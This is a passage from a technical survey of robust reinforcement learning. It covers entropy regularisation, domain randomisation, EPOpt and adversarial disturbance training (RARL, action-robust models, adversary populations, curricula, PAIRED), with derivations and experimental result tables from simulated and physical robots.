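over the states that the policy visits is at most $b/\alpha$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The worst attack then costs $b+\alpha(\log|A|-H)$ per step. With two actions, a fully random policy loses $b$, and a deterministic one loses a further $0.69\alpha$.

For changed transitions, Eysenbach and Levine proved only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and it applies only if the agent trains on a different reward. To protect a positive reward $r$ over an episode of $T$ steps, the agent must train on

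$$\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\log r+H(s'\,|\,s,a)$$

The last term is the entropy of the next state. Computing it requires knowledge of the environment, except where the noise is the same everywhere and the term can be dropped. The bound covers every transition model $\tilde p$ for which

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'|s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'|s_t,a)}$$

stays below a limit on average over the policy's nominal episodes, with integrals replacing the inner sum for continuous states and actions. This quantity is large when a transition that was common in training becomes rare. The limit grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger $\alpha$ protects against a wider set.

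The logarithm in $\bar r$ makes the guarantee weak when rewards are uneven. Apart from the entropy terms, the bound depends on the geometric mean of the rewards. If half the steps earn 1 and half earn 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.505 but the geometric mean is 0.1.

In one of Eysenbach and Levine's experiments, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole while an optimiser searched for the worst shift of the hole. Both the maximum-entropy policy and a standard policy succeeded when the shifts were small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy, which had learned many routes to the hole, still succeeded, and both failed at larger shifts. In a separate pushing task, only the largest entropy coefficient they tried protected against large disturbances.

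More entropy can also reduce robustness. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested agents controlling two dynamical systems with noisy observations. On one system, robustness kept improving as the entropy coefficient rose, but on the other it improved only until the coefficient reached an intermediate value and then declined.

Ashlag and colleagues proved that no penalty based only on the policy and the nominal transition model can reproduce the worst case over a set of transition models for every reward function. If every state and action earns the same reward, changing the transitions cannot change the return, so the penalty would have to be zero for every policy. They also showed that entropy regularisation can worsen the average of the lowest returns by any amount, because it does not favour policies with predictable returns.

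Ashlag and colleagues also tested state entropy regularisation, an existing method that rewards an agent for visiting varied states. They combined it with action entropy, the bonus for varied actions. They trained agents on an empty grid and on a task in which a robot arm pushes a puck, then blocked the usual route with a wall. Agents trained with state entropy succeeded more often than those trained with action entropy alone. Action entropy alone was slightly better when small obstacles were scattered over the grid. State entropy requires more data, because the agent has to estimate how its visits are distributed. With only a few episodes per estimate, it could leave the agent less robust than action entropy did.

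Derman and colleagues got around the impossibility result by letting the penalty depend on the values $V$, which contain information about the reward. If the adversary can also change a state's table of transition probabilities by any amount up to a Euclidean length of $\rho_P$, the penalty becomes

$$\lVert\pi_s\rVert_2\left(\rho+\gamma\rho_P\lVert V\rVert_2\right)$$

This version wrongly penalizes policies in the constant-reward task. If 100 states are all worth 10, the norm of $V$ is 100, and with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho_P=0.01$ the penalty for a deterministic policy is 0.9, even though uncertainty about transitions cannot affect its return. The penalty arises because the ball also contains tables whose entries do not sum to 1, so the adversary can reduce the total probability below 1. A later method by Kumar and colleagues excludes such tables but requires more computation.

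Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, used the penalty in a Q-learning algorithm and a deep version of it. Their proof that the planned policy is optimal requires $\rho_P$ to stay below about 0.011 for 100 states and $\gamma=0.9$. It also limits $\rho_P$ to the smallest transition probability in each state. In a grid where the agent moves one cell at a time, most transitions have probability zero, so this second limit is zero and the proof allows no transition uncertainty. The grid experiments used a radius of 0.01 and therefore do not meet the proof's conditions.

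The penalised version was still much faster. On a 10-by-10 grid, it converged in under four seconds, while robust Q-learning that solved an optimisation problem at every step took more than two minutes. The two policies resisted changed transitions about equally well. In the deep version, a penalised update was about nine times faster than a robust one and three to four times slower than an ordinary one. On three simulated control tasks with altered physics, the penalised method usually beat ordinary training and matched the robust method, but all three methods did about equally well when the mass of the pole in Cart-Pole changed.

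### Training on many simulators

Engineers who control the simulator can also vary it directly. In domain randomisation, each training episode uses different friction, masses or other parameters, and the agent maximises its average return. This requires no uncertainty set around each transition, and friction stays the same throughout an episode, as it does on a real floor. Kobayashi (2024), in *LiRA*, points out that the method needs a lot of simulated experience and assumes that the real world lies within the chosen range. A wider range is more likely to include the real world but also makes the policy more cautious.

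An average can hide rare failures. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues introduced in 2016, concentrates on the worst episodes instead:

1. Draw many sets of simulator parameters and run the current policy once with each.
2. Rank the episodes by return and keep only the lowest fraction, for example the worst tenth.
3. Update the policy on the episodes kept, then draw new parameters.

If EPOpt keeps every episode, it is the same as domain randomisation. In the earlier example of the walking robot, where one episode in ten is on ice, domain randomisation favours the stride over the shuffle. If EPOpt keeps only the worst tenth of episodes, all of them are on ice, and the shuffle scores higher, with 60 against the stride's 20. If it keeps the worst three tenths, two thirds of them are on carpet, and the stride again scores higher, with an average of about 73 against the shuffle's 67.

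EPOpt trains on only the lowest-return episodes and discards the rest, but a low return may reflect bad luck rather than a difficult simulator. It also draws simulator parameters at random, so it can miss rare, dangerous combinations. If such a combination appears once in a thousand draws, a batch of 100 episodes misses it about 90 per cent of the time.

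## Training against a learned disturbance agent

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second agent learns to create the bad conditions that EPOpt finds only by chance. Pinto and colleagues also wanted to avoid listing every physical quantity that might be wrong in a simulator. In their experiments, the adversary pushes on the robot's body rather than changing the simulated masses and friction.

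### Modelling errors as extra forces

RARL borrows H-infinity control's view of a modelling error as a disturbance. Suppose a cart's designers believe that its mass is $m$, but its true mass is $m+\Delta$. If the motor applies a force $u$, the acceleration $a$ satisfies

$$(m+\Delta)\,a=u\qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad m\,a=u-\Delta a$$

The heavy cart therefore moves exactly as the light one would under an additional force of $-\Delta a$. If the mass is wrong by 1 kg and the cart accelerates at 2 m/s², this force has a magnitude of 2 newtons. An adversary that can push with up to 2 newtons can imitate any mass error up to 1 kg, as long as the acceleration stays within 2 m/s².

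But the adversary can also produce forces that an error in the mass could not. Extra mass always resists acceleration, while the adversary can resist it at one moment and assist it at the next. Training against the adversary therefore prepares the agent for a mass that changes at every step, which can make the agent overcautious in the same way that a rectangular uncertainty set does.

*$H_\infty$ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) penalizes the disturber more for larger disturbances, as Morimoto and Doya's earlier algorithm does. RARL has no such penalty and only limits the maximum force its adversary can apply.

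### A zero-sum game

In every time step, both players observe the same state. The agent chooses the motor torques, and the adversary chooses forces on points of the body that the designer has picked. The simulator applies both at once. If the agent's reward is $r$, the adversary's is $-r$, which makes this a zero-sum game. Its solution is a pair of policies, $\mu$ for the agent and $\nu$ for the adversary, that achieves

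$$R^*=\max_\mu\min_\nu R(\mu,\nu)=\min_\nu\max_\mu R(\mu,\nu)$$

where $R$ is the agent's expected return. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone.

Standard methods for finding an equilibrium solve a small game for every observed data point, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of actions. Pinto and colleagues instead approximate the solution with the usual alternating training, in which one player stays fixed while the other learns. Both players start with random policies. The agent learns first, and each turn lasts for a set number of updates. This alternation doesn't always converge, and researchers later developed methods intended to fix that.

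The designer chooses how much robustness to train for by limiting the force the adversary can apply. Pinto and colleagues compare this limit to the fraction of worst episodes that EPOpt keeps, since a stronger adversary confines training to worse episodes. The comparison is loose because no formula converts a force into a fraction. As with other adversaries, the agent can't learn the task if the limit is too high.

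A simulated adversary can push on parts of the robot that have no motor, and it could even change the friction in the middle of a step. Pinto and colleagues contrast their design with a dual-control car, where a student and an instructor fight for control but can both act only through the car's controls.

### Why the adversary has to keep learning

An agent can overfit to a fixed adversary. If the adversary always pushes a walking robot to the left, the robot can learn to lean right, and it may then fall when the push stops. Random pushes avoid this but mostly cancel out. If each push is equally likely to go left or right, the chance that ten in a row go the same way is 1 in 512. A learned adversary can push the same way ten times in a row whenever that would topple the robot.

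Pinto and colleagues examined what their adversary had learned to do to a cart that balances a pole. When the cart was still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to go even faster to stay under the pole and could run off the end of its track. A push against the direction of travel would have done less harm, because the cart could have kept the pole up by slowing down.

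A learned adversary can also time its disturbances. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), an adversary creates model errors by changing the aerodynamic coefficients of a simulated small aircraft. In an example flight, it began to vary them more rapidly as the aircraft came out of a turn into straight flight, when the controllers may have been more vulnerable. Both a controller trained against the adversary and a conventional one did worse under adversarial model errors than under random ones, in 1,000 trials for each combination of controller and disturbance, with winds of up to 7 m/s.

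### Five simulated bodies

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five standard control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Both players used small neural networks trained with TRPO, and the baseline was TRPO without an adversary. The team trained 50 policies for each task and method, each from a different random seed. The table gives the best policy's return, with the standard deviation, when nothing disturbs it.

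| Simulated body | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three-link swimmer) | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

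RARL's best policy earned about 7 per cent more than the baseline's on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent more on Walker2d, but about 1 per cent less on Hopper and Swimmer. So the usual loss in natural return was small or absent.

The average return over all 50 seeds is more informative than the best policy's return, which does not show how reliable the training is. Judged by its best policy, a method that produced one policy scoring 5,000 and 49 that fell over would beat a method whose 50 policies all scored 4,900. RARL had the higher average on all four of the harder tasks, including the two where its best policy was slightly worse. On Hopper, its results also varied much less from seed to seed. Robustness needs separate tests, because returns measured without disturbances do not capture it.

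In one test, Pinto and colleagues froze the finished policies and trained a new adversary against them. RARL's policies kept more of their return than the baseline's, but they had an advantage because they had already been trained against similar adversaries.

Changes in physics are harder to prepare for, but RARL's policies also did better than the baseline's when the pole or torso was heavier or lighter than in training. When friction changed, the baseline's return fell sharply and RARL's fell less. When Pinto and colleagues varied mass and friction together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL got higher returns for most combinations. On Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary had pushed only on the feet during training, while the test changed the torso's mass. A force on a foot cannot exactly reproduce a heavier torso, so the H-infinity argument alone doesn't explain the gain on these two bodies.

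All of these comparisons are with agents trained without any disturbance. They show that training under disturbance helps, but not how much of the benefit requires a learned adversary.

### Disturbing the action itself

RARL needs a simulator in which an adversary can push on the body. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere only with the agent's actions, so the designer has to choose just one number, $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. They define two models:

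- In the probabilistic model, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$ at each step.
- In the noisy model, the robot always executes the blend $(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$.

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The agent commands 1 and the adversary commands −1. Under the probabilistic model, the motor receives 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1 at each step. Under the noisy model, it receives 0.8 at every step. The average command is the same, but the probabilistic model resembles a robot that somebody occasionally shoves, while the noisy model resembles a robot that is heavier than expected or has to work against a constant force.

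The probabilistic model is a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. It resembles the contamination model from the previous section but is less pessimistic, because the adversary can only cause transitions that some action could cause. Only one player's action takes effect in any step, so the agent's best action doesn't depend on what the adversary would have done in that step. Tessler and colleagues proved that the agent therefore has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

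In the noisy model, the agent may need to randomise. In a hypothetical one-step task, the reward is the square of the executed command, again with $\alpha=0.1$. If the agent always commands 1, the adversary responds with −1, and the reward is $0.8^2=0.64$. If the agent commands 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't predict the command's sign, and the expected reward is at least 0.81.

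For the probabilistic model, Tessler and colleagues gave an algorithm that provably converges. Each round finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best one-step reply. Each round multiplies the error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, which is 0.995 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.5$. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. To train those, they adapted the algorithm to DDPG, a method for training deterministic policies with continuous actions.

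Tessler and colleagues tuned the settings on Hopper, then tested both models on other MuJoCo bodies with changed masses and with random actions mixed in. In most tasks both models beat ordinary DDPG, even without disturbance. The probabilistic model gave steadier results on Hopper, where it worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, but it did worse than ordinary training on InvertedPendulum. They suggest that the settings didn't suit that task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

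In another experiment, the training data was collected without the adversary's interference, but the robust update was kept. The noisy model kept most of its advantage, which therefore came mainly from the update. The probabilistic model lost its advantage, which suggests that its agent had to experience the bad situations itself.

### Risk-seeking and semi-competitive adversaries

RARL still maximises an average return and gives no extra weight to rare disasters. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, changed how both players choose their actions. Each player has ten estimates of the value of every action, trained on different samples of its experience. The agent subtracts a multiple of the variance among these estimates from the action's value, and the adversary adds it:

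$$\hat Q_{\text{agent}}=Q-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)\qquad \hat Q_{\text{adv}}=Q+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

The adversary's reward is still the negative of the agent's. The variance of the value estimates measures how much they differ, which isn't quite the same as danger. If an action crashes the car half the time, the estimates can converge after training on enough crashes, leaving the variance low even though the action is dangerous.

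The agent and the adversary took turns driving a car in the racing simulator TORCS, with the adversary taking one step after every ten by the agent. The adversary joined only after 550,000 steps, because the agent earned no reward when the adversary started earlier. Pan and colleagues measured the penalty for crashes per episode, where zero is best, while a trained adversary interfered. Agents trained with random interference scored −2.1, and adding the risk term barely changed this, to −2.0. Agents trained with a learned adversary did better, scoring −1.0, and adding the risk term improved this to −0.1.

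Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, did change the adversary's reward. In a zero-sum game the strongest disturbance is almost always the adversary's best choice. It becomes predictable, and the agent overfits to it. In their semi-competitive game the adversary instead receives

$$r_2=-r_1+r_c$$

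where $r_1$ is the agent's reward and $r_c$ is a bonus for keeping the disturbance below its limit. Early in training a weak agent fails anyway, so the adversary can collect the bonus with small disturbances. As the agent improves, the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to cause failures.

Ma and colleagues trained agents to keep or change lanes on an empty simulated road, where leaving the road counted as a collision. They tried the zero-sum and the semi-competitive reward, each with both RARL and neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against an average of its opponent's past behaviour. Only the agents trained with the semi-competitive reward and fictitious self-play were consistently safe, with no collisions under heavy-tailed random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary.

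Ma and colleagues then changed the vehicle, either by limiting how fast it could steer or by varying the distance between its axles. Most adversarially trained agents drove worse than the TRPO baseline and failed more often. The semi-competitive agent with fictitious self-play was safer than the baseline and drove only slightly worse. These results suggest that resistance to disturbances does not always carry over to new physics. The steering limit imitated a real test vehicle, but the tests took place in simulation.

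Designers can also restrict an adversary to disturbances that could occur in nature. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) has an adversary that sets the wind. The algorithm caps the wind speed the adversary can request, smooths the request over time, limits how quickly the average wind can change, and adds random turbulence. These limits prevent the adversary from reversing a strong wind from one step to the next. The first stages of training have no wind.

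### Physical robots

An early hardware test used a pendulum with two motors on the same axle, one for the agent and one for the adversary. Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent to swing a 271-gram rod upright and keep it there, using 1,500 episodes in simulation and about 300 more on the device. They then tested it with weights of 20 to 80 grams fixed to the end of the rod. With no added weight, the agent performed about as well as one trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. As the weight increased, the ordinary agent soon failed, while the adversarially trained one earned much more reward on average. It also recovered faster from a sudden blow.

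*Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested policies on a robot claw that had to turn an object by 180 degrees. The adversary added its own command, scaled by an amplitude, to each joint's command. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy algorithm. All policies trained in simulation and then ran on the real claw without further training. The table shows how often the claw succeeded in 50 attempts per setting.

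| Disturbance and training | Amplitude 0.5 | Amplitude 0.8 | Amplitude 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, adversarial training | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Random, SAC | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Learned adversary, adversarial training | 86% | 4% | 2% |
| Learned adversary, SAC | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Against random disturbances at amplitude 0.8, the difference is only six attempts out of 50, which could be partly luck. The difference at amplitude 1.0 is far too large to be luck. Against the learned adversary, the protection was strong at 0.5 but almost gone at 0.8. The agent had trained at an amplitude of 0.6, so its robustness did not extend far beyond the disturbances it had practised against. The test also used the same adversary as training. A new adversary trained against the finished agent might have lowered the 86 per cent.

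In a separate simulated task, Jian and colleagues used a second robot arm as the adversary while the first arm tried to pick up a block. The second arm learned to push the block off the table or to reach in the way. Adversarial training raised the first arm's success rate from about 30 to about 50 per cent. When the second arm moved at random, the adversarially trained arm did slightly worse than the ordinarily trained one.

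More recently, *HAFO* (2025) trained a controller for humanoid robots by combining adversarial training of the upper body with a force curriculum. In simulation, the researchers pushed the robot from eight horizontal directions, either continuously or for one second, and increased the force until it lost its balance. In most directions, the controller withstood stronger pushes than a baseline controller and a version trained without the forces. On a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, it also completed several tasks that involved external forces.

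## Why disturbance training becomes unstable or overcautious, and the proposed repairs

Training against a learned adversary, as in RARL, can fail in three ways. The adversary can learn faster than the agent and make the agent fail in every episode, which leaves it nothing to learn from. The agent can learn to counter one particular adversary but remain vulnerable to others. It can also become so cautious that it performs badly when nothing disturbs it.

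Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. For example, to topple a pole, the adversary only has to push it the way it already leans, while the agent has to balance it at every step.

### A controller with a single gain

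A very small control problem shows how an adversary's strength affects caution and stability. An agent has to keep a cart close to a mark. The cart's distance from the mark is $x$, and in each step the agent moves the cart by $u$ and the adversary moves it by $w$:

$$x'=x+u+w$$

Each step costs the agent

$$x^2+u^2-\lambda w^2$$

The agent minimises the undiscounted total cost over all steps, and the adversary maximises it. The last term penalises the adversary for disturbing the system, as in Morimoto and Doya's algorithm, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger adversary.

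Under best play the total cost from position $x$ is $Px^2$ for some number $P$. In each step the players therefore choose $u$ and $w$ to minimise and maximise

$$x^2+u^2-\lambda w^2+P(x+u+w)^2$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $u=-Px'$ and $w=Px'/\lambda$. Substituting these into the equation of motion gives $x'=x/(1+kP)$ with $k=1-1/\lambda$, and the total cost then satisfies

$$P=1+\frac{P}{1+kP},\qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\tfrac12\left(1+\sqrt{1+4/k}\right)$$

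The agent's best action is $u=-Kx$, with gain $K=P-1$. The table shows the gain for several values of $\lambda$, each controller's cost without a disturbance, and the value of $\lambda$ below which an adversary could make that controller's cost unbounded.

| $\lambda$ in training | Gain $K$ | Cost from $x=1$, undisturbed | Unbounded cost if $\lambda$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
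| 5 | 0.725 | 1.65 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| Limit at 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 2 |

Training against a moderate adversary ($\lambda=5$) protects the agent from disturbances and raises the undisturbed cost by only 2 per cent, but near the limit the rise is 24 per cent. This is the simplest form of overcaution, since the agent corrects every deviation more strongly than it needs to when there are no disturbances.

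The solution is valid only while $\lambda$ exceeds $P$. Otherwise a harder push adds more to the future cost, $Pw^2$, than to the adversary's penalty, $\lambda w^2$. $\lambda$ and $P$ are equal at $\lambda=2$. With a gain of 1, the agent cancels the whole deviation in every step, so the next deviation equals the last push. That push adds $w^2$ to the agent's cost for the deviation and another $w^2$ for the correction. If the adversary's penalty is less than $2w^2$, it gains from every push, and no other controller can prevent this.

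The caution amounts to risk aversion. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* relies on this equivalence. The equilibrium policy of a game against a hypothetical adversary is also the best policy for an agent with exponential utility, which gives extra weight to very bad outcomes.

### Why alternating updates can destabilise the system

At $\lambda=3$ the cart problem has a good solution, but training may never reach it. Suppose the agent starts with the ordinary gain of 0.618 and the adversary learns first. If the adversary keeps pushing with a constant $c$, the cart settles at a distance of $1.618c$. The agent's cost is then $3.618c^2$ per step and the adversary's penalty is $3c^2$, so the total cost minus the total penalty grows for as long as the adversary keeps pushing. The adversary therefore has no best response to converge to, and more training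 brings the system closer to instability.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found this failure when they applied RARL's alternating updates to linear-quadratic problems, the class to which the cart belongs. One of their systems was

$$x'=2.7x-0.45u-0.15w$$

with $\lambda$ about 2.07. Their starting controller shrank $x$ to 63 per cent of its value in each undisturbed step. They kept it fixed and improved the adversary, and the system became unstable. They used exact gradients and tiny steps, so neither sampling noise nor a high learning rate was to blame.

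The remedy is to start from a controller against which the adversary has a best response. In the cart problem with $\lambda=3$, this requires a gain above 0.707. Zhang, Hu and Başar find such a controller by first reducing the H-infinity norm, which measures how strongly the worst disturbance can affect the cost.

Training can become unstable even from a suitable starting controller if each player trains for too long against a fixed opponent. In another run, Zhang, Hu and Başar began with a suitable controller and gave each player 100 updates per turn. The adversary converged, but the agent's next turn drove the system towards instability. The fixed adversary pushed in proportion to $x$, and the penalty on each push reduced the agent's cost. The agent could therefore lower its cost by letting $x$ grow.

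They proved that training the adversary to convergence after each small update of the agent avoids both problems. If the initial controller is suitable, every later one is too, and training reaches the equilibrium. Simpler schedules, such as updating both players at once, often worked from the same kind of start, but some failed. The proof covers only linear systems. RARL limits the adversary's force, so its costs cannot grow in quite this way. But a neural network that controls a walking robot has no comparable guarantee, and the robot can still fall in every episode.

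### Several adversaries at once

An agent that completes training may still have learned to counter only one opponent. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, argue that even a learned adversary may not prevent this. For example, a single adversary with the usual kind of policy cannot teach a walking robot that a strong, steady wind might come from either the north or the south.

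RAP trains several adversaries from different random starting weights. Each episode uses one of them, chosen at random, and only that adversary learns from the episode. If the agent adapts too closely to wind from the north, for example, an adversary that applies wind from the south can get more reward.

To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues paired agents with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against all the others, so their high return at the end of training was misleading. Agents trained against three adversaries did well against nearly all the others.

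They then removed the adversaries and changed the friction of individual body parts. The table gives the average return over eight such tests and ten seeds. The domain randomisation agents trained on random masses and frictions.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
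| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Vinitsky and colleagues found that extra adversaries helped a lot on Hopper, somewhat on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. Domain randomisation did better than the adversarial methods on Hopper and Ant but badly on HalfCheetah, where the agent learned to run well at low friction at the expense of its performance at higher friction. When they moved the training range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times normal friction, domain randomisation became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too. The adversarial methods did not need a well-chosen friction range.

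On Hopper, robustness peaked at three adversaries and then roughly declined as more were added. Total experience was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population had less of it, but Vinitsky and colleagues didn't establish that this caused the decline. They also couldn't say why populations help. The mixture of adversaries may matter, or a larger population may be more likely to contain one strong adversary.

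### Adding noise to the weights

A population is a small version of a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over policies. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, search for mixed strategies by adding random noise to both players' weights at each update. For the agent's weights $\theta$ the update is

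$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\nabla_\theta R+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\xi$$

where $R$ is the expected return, $\eta$ the step size, $\sigma$ the noise level and $\xi$ a random vector. The weights keep moving among good policies instead of settling on one, and the algorithm keeps running averages of them.

The noise also helps training leave points where both gradients are zero but the agent could do much better. Kamalaruban and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent picks $\theta$ and the adversary picks $\omega$, both between −2 and 2, and the agent receives

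$$\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$$

At $\theta=1$ and $\omega=0.5$, the gradient is zero for both players and the agent receives −0.25, though it would receive 2 by moving to $\theta=-2$. Ordinary gradient training provably ends at a point of this kind whenever it starts with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5. The noisy version of the training moves, on average, towards the equilibrium at zero.

Kamalaruban and colleagues report that their method earned higher returns than existing methods under changed conditions on several MuJoCo tasks, including the inverted pendulum, where earlier methods had failed. Agents trained with noisy updates but no adversarial objective did as well as or better than agents trained on the adversarial objective with ordinary gradients. The noise therefore improves robustness even without an adversary, so the full method's gains can't be attributed to the adversary alone.

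### Starting with a weaker adversary

If a strong adversary overwhelms a beginner, the designer can make it weaker at first. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, do this by controlling how reliably the adversary picks its most harmful push. In state $s$ it chooses push $w$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{-Q(s,w)/\tau}$$

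where $Q(s,w)$ is the agent's expected return after that push and $\tau$ is a temperature. If one push would leave the agent with a return of 8 and another with 10, the adversary picks the more harmful one 55 per cent of the time at $\tau=10$, 88 per cent at $\tau=1$ and 98 per cent at $\tau=0.5$.

Their algorithm, QARL, starts with a very high temperature, so the pushes are random and the agent can concentrate on learning the task. It then lowers the temperature as the agent improves. Reddi and colleagues report that QARL beat RARL and more recent methods in both performance and robustness on several MuJoCo locomotion and navigation tasks. The curriculum makes the equilibrium easier to reach but doesn't change it. By the end the agent faces a fully rational adversary, so if the force limit is too high, the final policy should still be overcautious.

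*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) instead adjusts the adversary's share of the action. It builds on Tessler and colleagues' noisy model, in which the robot executes a blend of the agent's and the adversary's actions. When the adversary's share was 20 per cent, the return in the unchanged environment fell clearly on Hopper and HalfCheetah. A 1 per cent share preserved the return, but the agents coped less well with changed masses on most tasks.

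A2P sets the share during training from the distance between the two players' actions. In its update formula, the share falls when this distance is above its recent average and rises when it is below, although the paper's explanation describes the reverse at one point. Distance is a rough guide to harm, because very different actions can have the same effect and a small difference can determine whether a robot falls.

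Liu and colleagues compared A2P with plain SAC and with a fixed adversary share on four MuJoCo bodies, each with 121 combinations of mass and friction. A2P was the most robust on all four, and its return during training stayed close to plain SAC's. However, one of their checks raises doubts about how much the adaptation matters. They varied the weight that the recent average gives to past distances. With a weight of 1, the average stays at its initial value of zero, so if the code follows the published formulas, every update lowers the adversary's share until it disappears. On Hopper, that version's return was 2,973 without an attack and 2,566 under an attack on its observations, compared with 3,043 and 2,621 for the best setting. The standard deviations were between about 480 and 810.

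### Rewarding damage per unit of force

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, give the adversary a reason to hold back without choosing a penalty such as $\lambda$. Their method, CoDRA, trains both players on a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{expected total cost to the agent}}{\text{expected total squared force}}$$

The adversary maximises the ratio and the agent minimises it. Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the agent's cost more than quadruples. When the cart starts on the mark, doubling every push exactly quadruples the cost, so the adversary gains nothing from larger pushes and has to find a more harmful pattern of pushes.

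If the agent incurs some cost even when undisturbed, an adversary can make the ratio enormous by applying almost no disturbance, because the cost is then divided by a number close to zero. The practical algorithm limits this effect by adding a constant to the denominators it uses for scaling. CoDRA also lacks the formal guarantee of H-infinity control, because it measures the ratio for one learned adversary rather than for the worst possible disturbance.

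Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two pendulum tasks with 20 seeds per method. On the double pendulum, with a constant sideways force of 4, CoDRA's average cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the best of the other methods. The pendulum fell in 8 per cent of episodes with CoDRA and in 54 to 100 per cent with the main comparison methods. At a force of 6, just outside the training range, it fell in 78 per cent of CoDRA's episodes. On the easier single pendulum, RARL had a lower cost than CoDRA both without a disturbance (0.59 against 1.91) and at a force of 6 (28.5 against 34.1).

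Even with no disturbance, CoDRA's cost on the double pendulum was about one-thirtieth of ordinary DDPG's, which suggests that the ordinary agents had not learned the task well. CoDRA also rescales the agent's own updates, and no comparison method used this rescaling without an adversary, so part of the gain may come from steadier training.

The original RARL experiments left open whether the adversary has to learn at all. Lee and Lee compared RARL with a DDPG agent trained with random pushes on the same part of the body. On the double pendulum, the DDPG agent did better at forces up to 2, but RARL did better at the stronger forces of 4 and 6. On the single pendulum, RARL did better without a disturbance, at the largest force and in the worst combination of masses. A learned adversary is therefore not reliably better than random pushes.

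### Tasks that another learner can solve

In all these methods, the adversary profits when the agent fails, even if no agent could have succeeded. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues proposed PAIRED, which changes the adversary's goal. The adversary designs whole tasks, such as the layout of a maze, and a second learner, called the antagonist, attempts the same tasks as the agent. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the agent's regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible:

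$$\text{regret}\approx G_{\text{antagonist}}-G_{\text{agent}}$$

The earlier walking robot earned 100 on carpet and 20 on ice with a long stride, and 70 on carpet and 60 on ice with a shuffle. If the adversary can also put the robot in a pit, where every gait earns 0, both gaits have a worst-case return of 0, so the max-min objective no longer favours the shuffle. But the pit produces no regret, because the antagonist earns 0 there too. The stride's largest regret is 40, on ice, and the shuffle's is 30, on carpet, so minimising the largest regret still favours the shuffle over the stride.

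The same reward produces a curriculum. The adversary gets the most reward from tasks that the antagonist can solve and the agent cannot, so once the agent masters those tasks, the adversary has to find others. If training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's policy minimizes worst-case regret, but neural networks are not guaranteed to reach one.

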